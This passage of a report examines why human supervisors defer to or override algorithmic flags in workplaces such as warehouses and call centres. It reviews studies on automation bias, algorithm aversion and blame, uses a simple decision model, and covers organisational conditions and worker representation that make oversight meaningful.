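If overseers defer mostly because of errors of judgement, they should defer even when they have nothing to lose by objecting, and many would say in private that the system's flag was right. Better information and feedback should make them defer less. If they defer mostly because of incentives, many would admit in private that the flag was wrong, and they should defer less once the employer changes who takes the blame, even without new information. Amazon's managers in Poland fit the second pattern, since they doubted the software but feared reprisals. Most experiments test judgement because planting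 a wrong recommendation in a laboratory is easier than threatening somebody's career.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. A supervisor who approves a mistaken flag makes an error of commission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both errors with older kinds of automation, in aviation and other settings. It adds that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

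One of the largest effects comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience helped, but even they accepted many of the mistakes.

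Doctors did better in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Each of 46 doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with links to its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times (65%), whereas people who deferred blindly would have kept almost none.

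Doctors who thought that none of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. The doctors judged the sources themselves, so those already half persuaded by the answer may have read them generously. Still, the result suggests that a wrong flag may be harder to reject when it comes with an exact list of times, even though the list doesn't explain why the scanner was inactive.

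Training doesn't eliminate deference. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others 84.9%. The others had correct recommendations rather than none, so part of the gap may come from good advice that the first group missed. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the bias.

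Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they calculate them differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice from an AI. But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the figure doesn't measure how often experts accepted wrong advice when they received it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public and found automation bias rates below 10% in both groups, but it counted only errors of commission.

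Bias against a group can be particularly hard to notice when a supervisor reviews one case at a time. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants showed little racial bias without recommendations, but mirrored the AI's bias when they received them. Wilson told the University of Washington (2025) that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". A warehouse supervisor could face the same difficulty if software flagged older workers twice as often as younger ones, because no single flag would show the disparity.

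### Rejecting good advice

People also reject software that performs better than they do, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

Such distrust leads supervisors to override the system, often badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who used an algorithm to help decide on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. A supervisor who stops trusting the time-off-task measure after a week of scanner failures could similarly excuse everybody, including workers who really were hiding in the break room.

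Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for both problems at once in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay money lent to them. The researchers trained AI models to predict how well each person would do. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two of these people, presented as job or loan applicants. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

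About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants didn't closely follow either the fair AI or the discriminatory one, although most would have earned more by always following either. When the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

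The discriminatory AI still affected the results. Professionals who decided alone had favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. Applicants from Italy were also disadvantaged. Overseers can reject a lot of advice and still pass on the system's bias if they don't reject biased recommendations more often than others, so a high override rate would have been misleading here.

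In later interviews and workshops, thirteen participants saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge their employer's guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without feedback, an overseer can remain too trusting or too suspicious of the AI for years.

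### The case against relying on overseers

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and often make the decision worse when they override it. Second, the policies help to justify the use of faulty algorithms, because a human's presence reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

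Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before using it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit that justification to public review.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. The dermatology doctors rejected about two thirds of the algorithm's wrong answers when their own were correct, and became more accurate overall. Green was also writing about governments, whose officials often know a person only from a file, whereas a warehouse supervisor can go and look at the scanner.

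The argument about false reassurance holds even if overseers are moderately good. If they catch 30% of wrong flags, some workers benefit. But if the company uses its overseers as a reason not to fix the software, workers affected by the other 70% may keep receiving penalties that a better system would have prevented. Green's demand for evidence is also reasonable. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked Uber for something similar, and the company couldn't provide it.

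### When deferring is the sensible choice

An overseer with excellent judgement may still let wrong flags stand. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why. Suppose the overseer thinks that a flag is wrong with probability *p*, and that three things matter:

- *B* is the overseer's personal gain from correcting an error, such as a worker's trust or a clear conscience.
- *C* is the blame for a mistaken override, when the flag turns out to have been correct.
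- *E* is the effort of overriding, which the overseer spends in either case.

The overseer overrides when the expected gain exceeds the expected blame plus the effort:

pB > (1 − p)C + E

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives the threshold:

p > (C + E) / (B + C)

With *B* = 1, *C* = 4 and *E* = 0.5, the threshold is 4.5/5, or 0.9, so the overseer confirms a flag even when 80% sure that it is wrong. With *B* = 2, *C* = 1 and *E* = 0.2, the threshold is 1.2/3, or 0.4, and the same person with the same evidence overrides some flags that are probably right. If *E* is larger than *B*, the threshold exceeds 1 and the overseer never overrides a flag, even when certain that it is wrong.

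| Situation | B | C | E | Overrides if the chance of an error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, heavy blame | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Small gain, no blame | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Larger gain, little blame | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Larger gain, little blame, time pressure | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 60% |
| Larger gain, heavy blame | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 70% |

Any of these thresholds may be wrong for the worker. If penalising an innocent person is ten times as bad as excusing a guilty one, and we ignore the effort involved, an overseer should override whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%.

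**Missing information** mainly affects *p*. Suppose 15% of flags are wrong and the dashboard doesn't show which. A supervisor who looks only at the dashboard has to put *p* at 15% for every flag. That is below every threshold in the table, so the supervisor clears none of them.

Asking the worker would help, but the supervisor has to make the effort before knowing whether the flag is wrong. Assume that asking always settles the matter and is the only effort involved. Asking is then worthwhile if 0.15 × *B* is greater than *E*. With *B* = 1 and *E* = 0.5, the expected gain is only 0.15, so the supervisor never asks and catches no wrong flags. With *B* = 2 and *E* = 0.2, the expected gain is 0.3, so the supervisor always asks and catches every wrong flag. Real answers are often ambiguous, which makes the difference less extreme and makes *C* relevant again, because the supervisor may believe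 a false excuse.

Experiments support the idea that people defer more when checking or correcting a system takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. It adds that explanations of how the AI reached its answer don't consistently help, and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

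**Time pressure** raises *E*, because every conversation takes time away from other work. If *E* rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in the example, the expected gain of 0.3 no longer justifies asking. Green similarly told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025).

The evidence from pathology is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure left the frequency of automation bias at about 7% but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. However, the experts already had the tissue image in front of them, while a warehouse supervisor may have to cross the building to find out what happened. Haste is most likely to affect supervisors by discouraging them from making that trip, and the experiment doesn't test this.

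**Being scored by the same system** can change both *B* and *C*. If clearing a flag lowers the supervisor's own recorded output, *C* goes up. But removing an hour of wrongly recorded idle time may improve the team's average, which raises *B*. Supervisors therefore have most reason to correct the mistakes that make them look bad too. If the employer also counts overrides, as Amazon planned to do with manual staffing changes, even justified ones count against the supervisor, which raises *E* in the model.

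Incentives can also produce too many overrides. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models workers who override an algorithm to show that they are skilled, since someone who always agrees with it may have trouble justifying their job. Their overrides are often less accurate than the algorithm. Such overrides seem more likely among judges or pricing experts, whose employers value their judgement, than among supervisors whose employers treat overrides as a problem.

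### Does blame change decisions?

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model the downside of overriding more formally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a decision-maker suffers an extra loss only after a mistake that went against the recommendation. For example, a judge who releases a dangerous defendant is in more trouble if the software recommended jail.

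Their approach helps separate two parts of *C*: the harm from a mistaken override and the blame for contradicting the software. Suppose excusing a guilty worker and penalising an innocent one each do one unit of harm, and overriding takes no effort. The overseer should then clear a flag when it is more likely wrong than right. If the company adds three units of blame for contradicting the software, *C* becomes 4 and the threshold rises from 50% to 80%. An overseer who is 70% sure that the flag is wrong now confirms it, so their knowledge of the case no longer affects the outcome.

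Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) found evidence of such an effect in Kentucky bail decisions made between 2011 and 2013. Judges could already see software's predictions of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. From June 2011, they also received an explicit recommendation not to demand money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change.

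Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for these defendants compared with those at high risk, who received no such recommendation. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk scores, so some of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, Albright attributed a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions to the recommendations themselves, for cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

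This is hard to explain as a result of judges learning something new about defendants. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability, because whoever designed the system shares the blame if the defendant commits another crime. The results are consistent with that but don't prove it, since judges may also have seen the recommendation as a sign of what the court system wanted. Both explanations concern what the institution expects, so neither requires judges to overestimate the software.

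The Kentucky recommendations made judges more lenient. A workplace system that recommends penalties could use the same protection from blame to make supervisors harsher.

### Blame without control

Overseers who defer to the system can still be blamed when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the people closest to an automated system are often held responsible for failures they had little control over. Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as the crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver.

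One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators inferred from misleading readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had not repaired a recurring fault with clogged filters, yet the press initially blamed human error. A journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened.

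In another case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had not correctly identified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The operators at Three Mile Island were blamed for overriding the system, and the driver in Arizona was blamed for failing to override it. In the model, fear of being blamed for overriding raises *C*, while fear of being blamed for not overriding raises *B*, because correcting an error also protects the overseer. Whether people defer therefore depends partly on which mistake they expect others to notice.

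A warehouse supervisor's mistake is usually easier to notice when they wrongly override the system than when they wrongly defer to it. Excusing a worker who was really idle may show up in the day's output, but nobody looks into an undeserved warning unless the worker complains. Deferring is therefore safer for the supervisor on most days. If a dismissal ends up in court, however, the employer can point to the supervisor who approved it. Amazon defended its Baltimore system by noting that supervisors could override it. Elish's argument applies if those supervisors had the formal power to do so but lacked the time, information or backing to use it.

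The tendency to blame the human operator for a system's failure may apply less often to work penalties than to accidents. Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, and expects the pattern to appear soon after highly publicised events, whereas an unfair warning at work rarely makes the news. Elish also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators had traced the fault to the software by the time the story became public, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians.

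### From the laboratory to the warehouse

How much people defer in an experiment depends heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the decision and good reason to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker in studies of experts doing tasks from their own work, which included all four studies without such evidence.

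Supervisors resemble those experts in some ways. They know the workers, the aisles and the usual faults, so they often have evidence that the software lacks, and they repeatedly see the system fail. The managers who asked Amazon to switch off its staffing controls clearly didn't assume the software was right, so automation bias alone is less likely to explain why supervisors don't overturn flags.

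But experience on the floor doesn't fully protect supervisors from deferring to the system. The dermatology doctors gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they had an answer to defend. A supervisor usually learns of a worker's ten idle minutes from the software's flag, and so starts from the software's version of events. The experiments may therefore underestimate automation bias among supervisors. They may also overestimate it, because researchers often build participants' trust in the system first or give them wrong advice they can't check.

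Experiments also leave out most of the conditions that make deferring reasonable at work. Participants don't have a shift to run, a boss who dislikes exceptions or a target they might miss if they clear a flag. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that even in recruitment, few studies have compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by both together. The direct evidence on disciplinary flags in warehouses comes from interviews and documents. It suggests that supervisors often recognise mistakes, but that fear, the effort involved and company rules limit what they do about them.

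It may be impossible to tell from a single decision why an overseer deferred. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that an overseer was biased, partly because people may disagree about what the right decision would have been. An employer could learn more by having supervisors privately record how likely they think each flag is to be wrong before they decide what to do about it. If supervisors rate wrong flags as probably correct, their judgement is at fault, but if they rate them as probably wrong and confirm them anyway, the employer should look at what it rewards and punishes.

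The laboratory results probably apply more directly to remote reviewers than to supervisors who have worked beside the same people for years. Like the participants in many experiments, remote reviewers judge a stranger from a file, see many cases in a row and may never learn whether they were right. The software has also often selected the evidence they see. Automation bias could therefore explain more of their behaviour than it does of those supervisors' behaviour.

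## Which organisational conditions make oversight real?

Employers control much of what makes overseers defer. They decide whether a supervisor may cancel a warning, what the dashboard shows, how many flags arrive in a shift, and what happens to a supervisor who keeps disagreeing. Research and official guidance point to seven conditions for real oversight: authority to override without asking permission, access to the data and reasons behind a flag, enough time per case, protection from reprisal, targets that don't penalise corrections, a way for individual corrections to lead to changes in the system, and worker representation.

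Most of the evidence comes from workplaces that lacked one of these conditions. These cases show that a missing condition can ruin oversight, but not how much oversight improves when an employer supplies it.

An employer that fails on one condition can't make up for it by doing well on the others. Suppose supervisors correct a wrong flag only when they have the authority, the information, the time and the nerve, and each of these is present in 80% of cases, independently of the others. They correct about 41% of wrong flags (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the employer raises the first three to 100% but reprimands supervisors until they have the nerve in only 10% of cases, they correct only 10% of wrong flags.

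Some of the most detailed official advice is in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March. The authority published its final guidance that July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The draft is for organisations that want to keep their decisions from counting as "solely automated" under the GDPR, and consists largely of questions they should ask themselves. Because it draws on legal guidelines, court decisions, academic work and the regulator's own experience, it is a good guide to what a regulator will look for, but weaker evidence of what works than a field study.

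### Authority to override without permission

If a supervisor needs a second signature to clear a flag, confirming it is easier, and the second signer probably hasn't seen the broken workstation. Requiring approval for penalties can instead protect workers, as at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse, where human resources had to approve every write-up. An employer that wants real oversight should let one person cancel a warning but require two people to impose a serious one.

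Authority clearly isn't enough by itself. Polish job-centre advisers rarely used theirs, and most American bail judges used it badly.

An employer can also give supervisors authority that they are unable to use. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives a hypothetical example of a manager who receives an email alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees immediately that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change the record. An inspector could check for this problem by watching a supervisor try to clear a test flag.

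### Information and time

An overseer who sees only what the software processed can do little more than repeat its calculation. The Dutch draft therefore asks whether assessors (its word for overseers who decide individual cases) have, or can get, more information than the algorithm. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in later than colleagues, and the assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment.

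Before the system deactivated Sebastian Galassi's account, nobody at Foodinho seems to have checked why he had stopped responding. A Dutch court accepted Uber's claim of real human involvement only for the driver the company had interviewed.

The order in which overseers see information may matter too, because people tend to stick with what they see first. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests having assessors decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, a technique called cognitive forcing. A warehouse could show the supervisor the time and place of each gap, ask for a provisional view, and then reveal the recommended penalty. The dermatology doctors who often resisted wrong advice had also given their own answers before seeing it.

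Some software may be too complex for this to help. Organisations and others who responded to the Dutch consultation argued that meaningful intervention becomes impossible when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. This is slightly overstated, because a reviewer facing an opaque fraud score can still call the driver and check their trips. But the reviewer won't know which trip raised the score and may investigate the wrong one. A rule that flags ten minutes without a scan avoids this problem because the reviewer knows what triggered it.

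Employers can meet a demand for access by opening a database with hundreds of fields that nobody has time to read, or by showing a risk score of 0.5 without explaining the scale.

The Dutch draft doesn't set a minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. It advises organisations to measure, before introducing the system, how long assessors need. It also cites research by Ben Wagner on people who moderated content for a large social network and typically had a few seconds per item. Wagner concluded that their presence suggested human control where there was very little.

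The best evidence that supervisors need enough time is simple arithmetic. Whatever experiments find about rushed decisions, a supervisor with 36 seconds per flag can't cross a warehouse to talk to anyone. It is less certain that supervisors would use extra time to investigate, particularly if they could use it for work their boss measures. An employer can also claim to allow ten hours a month for reviews while requiring the supervisor to run a shift during those hours.

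### Reprisals and targets

A supervisor who fears being punished for an override may confirm a flag they believe is wrong. The Dutch draft cites a study of Polish job centres by Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zielenska. Staff received a handbook stating that the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the tool warned them not to correct people's profiles, because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves".

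The managers at Amazon's Polish warehouses described similar reprimands and loss of support. The same caution therefore appeared in two very different organisations. However, both studies rely heavily on interviews, and neither estimates how many more errors people would have corrected if they had felt safe.

It is hard to protect supervisors who override an algorithm while also auditing their decisions. An auditor needs a record of overrides, but keeping one was part of what frightened the Polish advisers. The Dutch Data Protection Authority acknowledges that monitoring can discourage people from questioning an algorithm. It says assessors shouldn't be punished for a mistake, but the employer must still be able to judge the quality of their work. One solution is to audit a sample of both cleared and confirmed flags, and to ask supervisors for a short reason in either case, because confirming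 remains easier if only overrides need one.

A written ban on retaliation, such as the one in the Platform Work Directive, may not stop an employer from passing over a difficult supervisor for promotion, which is much harder to prove than a dismissal.

Targets can discourage corrections even if nobody gets angry, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. A supervisor whose bonus depends on output loses a little of it with every inquiry. At Zara, new measures on managers' screens changed how often they overrode the pricing software, but the company wanted fewer overrides. It is unclear whether a better target would lead supervisors to catch more unfair warnings.

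An employer could abolish its limit on overrides but keep a production target that no supervisor can meet while investigating flags. To avoid this, it would have to count the time spent investigating as part of the supervisor's output, or lower the target to allow for it.

### From one correction to a change in the system

When a supervisor excuses a worker who was flagged because a label printer failed, the system still flags the next person who uses that printer. Someone has to collect these corrections, notice what they have in common and change the software or the equipment. The Dutch draft says organisations should be able to adapt both the algorithm and the process in response to assessors' feedback, but warns against making assessors responsible for supervising the whole process.

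Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) describe one of the clearest examples in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO). At hotels in Las Vegas, an employer gave housekeepers an app that decided the order in which they cleaned rooms. Housekeepers had previously chosen the order themselves, and many found the app made their work harder and less efficient.

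The Culinary Union had negotiated the right to bargain over new technology. Housekeepers wrote down where the app sent them and turned the notes into maps of their zigzag routes. The union also asked for the app's data, and a member's son wrote a program to search it for days when someone had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. The search found hundreds of such days within a couple of months. The union had the app's developers attend the negotiations and showed them the maps. The resulting agreement gave housekeepers back their discretion and made excessive workloads easier to detect.

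A supervisor who looked at one housekeeper's route on one day would probably have missed the pattern. The account relies mainly on an interview with a union researcher, so the employer might describe the negotiations differently. But the union obtained data that individual workers didn't have and used it to get the rule changed.

A channel for corrections is better judged by how many repeated complaints led to a change, and how long each change took, than by the existence of a suggestion box, because the suggestions may go unread.

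### Call centres in Germany and Norway

Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady compared call centres at two similar telecommunications companies in *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2022). Worker representatives at both companies protected employees' privacy and discretion, but they relied on different sources of power.

In Germany, management needs the works council's agreement before it uses technology to monitor workers' performance or behaviour. The works council at the German company used this right to negotiate rules in advance. Management had to consult the council before buying new technology and outline digitalisation plans for the next two years, according to Greco (2023), in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*, an account of the study from Cornell University.

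At the Norwegian company, management introduced video monitoring that could record workers' screens. When the union couldn't reach a compromise, it complained to the national data protection authority, which ruled that the monitoring was illegal. Management then returned to negotiations. Doellgast and colleagues report that a joint taskforce later placed restrictions on using speech analysis software to identify individual workers' performance.

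The German approach can settle a dispute before a system affects anyone. But according to Greco, Doellgast points out that Norway's data protection laws cover all workers, whereas many German workers have no collective agreement or only a weak works council. An employee of a small German warehouse with no works council to exercise bargaining rights may get more help from a regulator.

Agreements at Deutsche Telekom show how representation can affect individual flags. According to Doellgast and colleagues, managers may see performance figures only for groups of at least five employees. Employees can see their own figures and decide whether to share them with a team leader, who isn't allowed to ask for them. Analytics tools must not make decisions without human oversight, and an expert group with equal numbers from each side reviews the tools.

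Suppose four call-centre workers each handle ten calls an hour and a fifth handles five. The team leader sees only the average of nine. To find out what is wrong, the leader has to talk to people, and the fifth worker can't receive an automatic warning, justified or not. The agreement protects workers mainly by preventing individual flags, so an overseer has little to override, but a leader may take longer to notice someone who needs help.

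Works councillors at Deutsche Telekom and IBM Germany, which has a similar agreement, told the ILO researchers that the rules had improved health and safety and made staff more positive about the software. The councillors had negotiated these rules themselves, so their opinion isn't independent. The researchers didn't compare the number of unfair penalties before and after the rules took effect.

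### Anonymous data in German logistics

A German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees went further in its monitoring than most call centres. *Between control and participation*, by Martin Krzywdzinski, Daniel Schneiß and Andrea Sperling, describes how the company had workers wear sensors and placed others around its sites. Each sensor produced 3,000 to 4,000 data points a second, which software used to recognise movements such as walking, bending and lifting. The system could have monitored individual workers in real time.

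The works council and management tested the sensor system at four sites and then agreed on limits. Workers could refuse to take part, the data had to be anonymous, the sensors could not record during breaks, and nobody could use the results to monitor individual performance. Management used the data to improve layouts, buy packing machines and replace shelving that made people bend too much, and did not raise performance targets or cut jobs. The researchers credit much of this to negotiations with the works council and local managers.

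But workers had little influence once the company had their data. Before the two weeks of measurements, engineers had asked them about awkward workplaces, faulty machines and waiting times. Afterwards, engineers, data scientists and local managers interpreted the results without them. The company held no workshops where workers could suggest improvements. Some workers called themselves "lab rats", and engineers said that workers who distrusted the measurements sometimes removed sensors or slowed down on purpose.

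That matters because the engineers acknowledged that the data always contained some incorrect measurements. A map might also show people taking a long route to a shelf because pallets regularly block the shorter one. An engineer who doesn't ask the workers about it could redesign the wrong part of the building. The agreement prevented unfair individual penalties, but it did little to help workers correct mistaken conclusions about their work.

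This case covers one company, and the researchers formally interviewed only managers, engineers and data scientists. They spoke to workers informally during a two-day visit. They didn't study individual warnings, so the case doesn't show whether a works council makes supervisors better at catching wrong ones.

### When representatives lack power

Works councils can't always regulate algorithmic management. Wood's 2024 review cites three studies in which low union membership and limited collective bargaining left them unable to do so. Besides legal rights, council members need time, expertise and colleagues who will support them in a dispute. Doellgast and colleagues cite research on a German engineering company and a food-delivery company where works councils struggled to understand and monitor the systems, even with help from unions and access to outside experts.

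According to Wood, Mathieu Dupuis similarly found that a union's influence in Canadian aluminium manufacturing depended on the technology already in place, on whether the company had stable markets and competed on quality instead of price, and on the union's own power. Sources of that power include workers' position in production, the strength of their organisation, their legal rights and public support.

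Warehouses are probably a harder case than aluminium plants because they employ many people relative to their equipment and often compete on cost. Another study in Wood's review, by Krzywdzinski and colleagues, found that wearable devices led to standardised tasks, staff cuts and fewer decisions for workers in labour-intensive workplaces where workers had little bargaining power. Where workers had more power, the same standardisation made the work less intense. Wood also cites research on Belgian warehouses as evidence that strong unions make a difference there.

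These comparisons don't isolate the effect of representation. A company that competes on quality may have both a strong union and less interest in pushing people to work faster. If its supervisors treat workers fairly, the union may be only part of the reason.

Some agreements deal with discipline directly. Doellgast and colleagues describe several:

- At the American delivery company UPS, a 2023 contract bars managers from disciplining drivers solely on the basis of GPS, vehicle data or forward-facing cameras. A union official said this had reduced micromanagement and discipline.
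- At Parcelforce in Britain, managers may not use data on braking, cornering and acceleration for discipline at all. Union representatives receive the same training on the system as depot managers.
- At Amazon's Alexa business in Germany, a 2020 agreement prevents the company from using algorithm-generated performance data to promote or dismiss people. The works council obtained it after a dispute that went to arbitration.

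The word "solely" weakens the UPS rule, as it does Article 22 of the GDPR, because a manager might add one minor observation to the data and claim to have complied. Parcelforce's ban is harder to evade, although a manager could still use the data to decide whom to watch.

Companies can also obtain workers' consent without giving them much influence. When HD Hyundai Heavy Industries in South Korea installed facial recognition for subcontracted workers, all 191 subcontractors agreed and 93% of the workers signed consent forms. A union argued that managers had pressured them by suggesting that their contracts might not be renewed. More than 4,000 of the workers later signed a petition against the surveillance.

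### Strengthening individuals or institutions?

Much of the guidance aims to strengthen individual overseers. Somebody has to look at individual cases because testing before launch can't predict every worker's circumstances, such as a dentist's appointment. Ben Green and other critics would put more weight on the institution. They want organisations to test a system together with its overseers before using it, audit it afterwards, and leave some decisions unautomated.

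The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that organisations can blame assessors for harm caused by a bad design or by the decision to use an algorithm at all. Human intervention then becomes a "band-aid" on a broken process. The warning draws on Green and Wagner's discussion of the issue at a conference on human oversight in September 2024. The regulator recommends training and authority for assessors, as well as testing, impact assessments and keeping responsibility with the organisation.

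The best balance depends partly on what causes the errors. Suppose a warehouse system raises 1,000 flags in a month and 150 are wrong, 100 because of faulty equipment and a badly chosen threshold, and 50 because of workers' individual circumstances. Assume that good supervisors catch 60% of each kind, and that an audit can prevent 90 of the 100 caused by the equipment and threshold.

| Approach | Wrong flags prevented by the audit | Wrong flags corrected by supervisors | Wrong flags that stand |
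|---|---|---|---|
| Good supervisors only | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| Audit only | 90 | 0 | 60 |
| Both | 90 | 36 | 24 |

The audit also reduces the number of flags supervisors have to check from 1,000 to 910. Good supervisors would matter more if most errors were due to individual circumstances, but if nearly all came from an unreasonable target, changing the target or forbidding penalties based on it would help far more than better supervision.

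Institutional oversight can be a formality, just as a supervisor's sign-off can. An employer may define errors narrowly, test its software under ideal conditions and hire an auditor who wants more work from it. Tests and audits therefore need to involve someone independent of management, such as a regulator or a works council with access to an expert.

IBM Germany's agreement combines the two approaches. Doellgast and colleagues report that it prohibits automated decisions with immediate effects on employees unless a human oversees them, but permits low-risk uses such as training recommendations that only the employee and their supervisor can see. Uses in between, such as career planning, need further oversight or negotiation. A council of AI experts and representatives of both sides discusses employees' complaints and reviews the AI's recommendations, which it can correct.

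The experiments on deference provide strong evidence against relying on individuals alone. Support for institutional measures comes largely from negotiated agreements and reasonable proposals, and few of the supporting studies count the wrong decisions that audits or bans prevented. An employer should probably first remove the causes of repeated errors and the penalties that no one can check properly, then give supervisors enough time and protection to deal with the remaining flags.

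### Does discretion lead to favouritism?

Giving supervisors more freedom also lets them favour their friends or a particular group. Some Amazon workers in the United States already thought that getting on well with a manager helped keep their records accurate. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, professionals who decided without AI favoured women.

The Dutch draft accepts that people may have biases an algorithm doesn't. It warns that if assessors see people sorted alphabetically by location, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face an investigation than someone from Zoetermeer. A tired supervisor who works down a list could treat workers just as arbitrarily. Yet one purpose of the final guidance is to prevent unintentional exclusion and discrimination, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch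 government notice.

Removing supervisors' discretion wouldn't necessarily make the outcome fair. Software may give everyone with 36 idle minutes the same warning, but a worker whose printer keeps failing will collect more idle minutes than an equally diligent colleague. Someone has to find out what caused the idle minutes in order to treat equally diligent workers alike.

Employers can limit favouritism without removing supervisors' discretion. They can publish a list of accepted explanations, let supervisors add others with a written reason, require a second person to approve dismissals, and let workers appeal. They can also compare how many flags each supervisor clears, as long as an auditor re-examines some of the cases before drawing a conclusion.

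These safeguards take time and aren't worth using for every decision. A simple public rule may be fairer than a supervisor's judgement when the stakes are low, for example in deciding who chooses a break time first. The argument for discretion is strongest when a person could lose their job and the data may misrepresent what they did.

### One dismissal, handled in two ways

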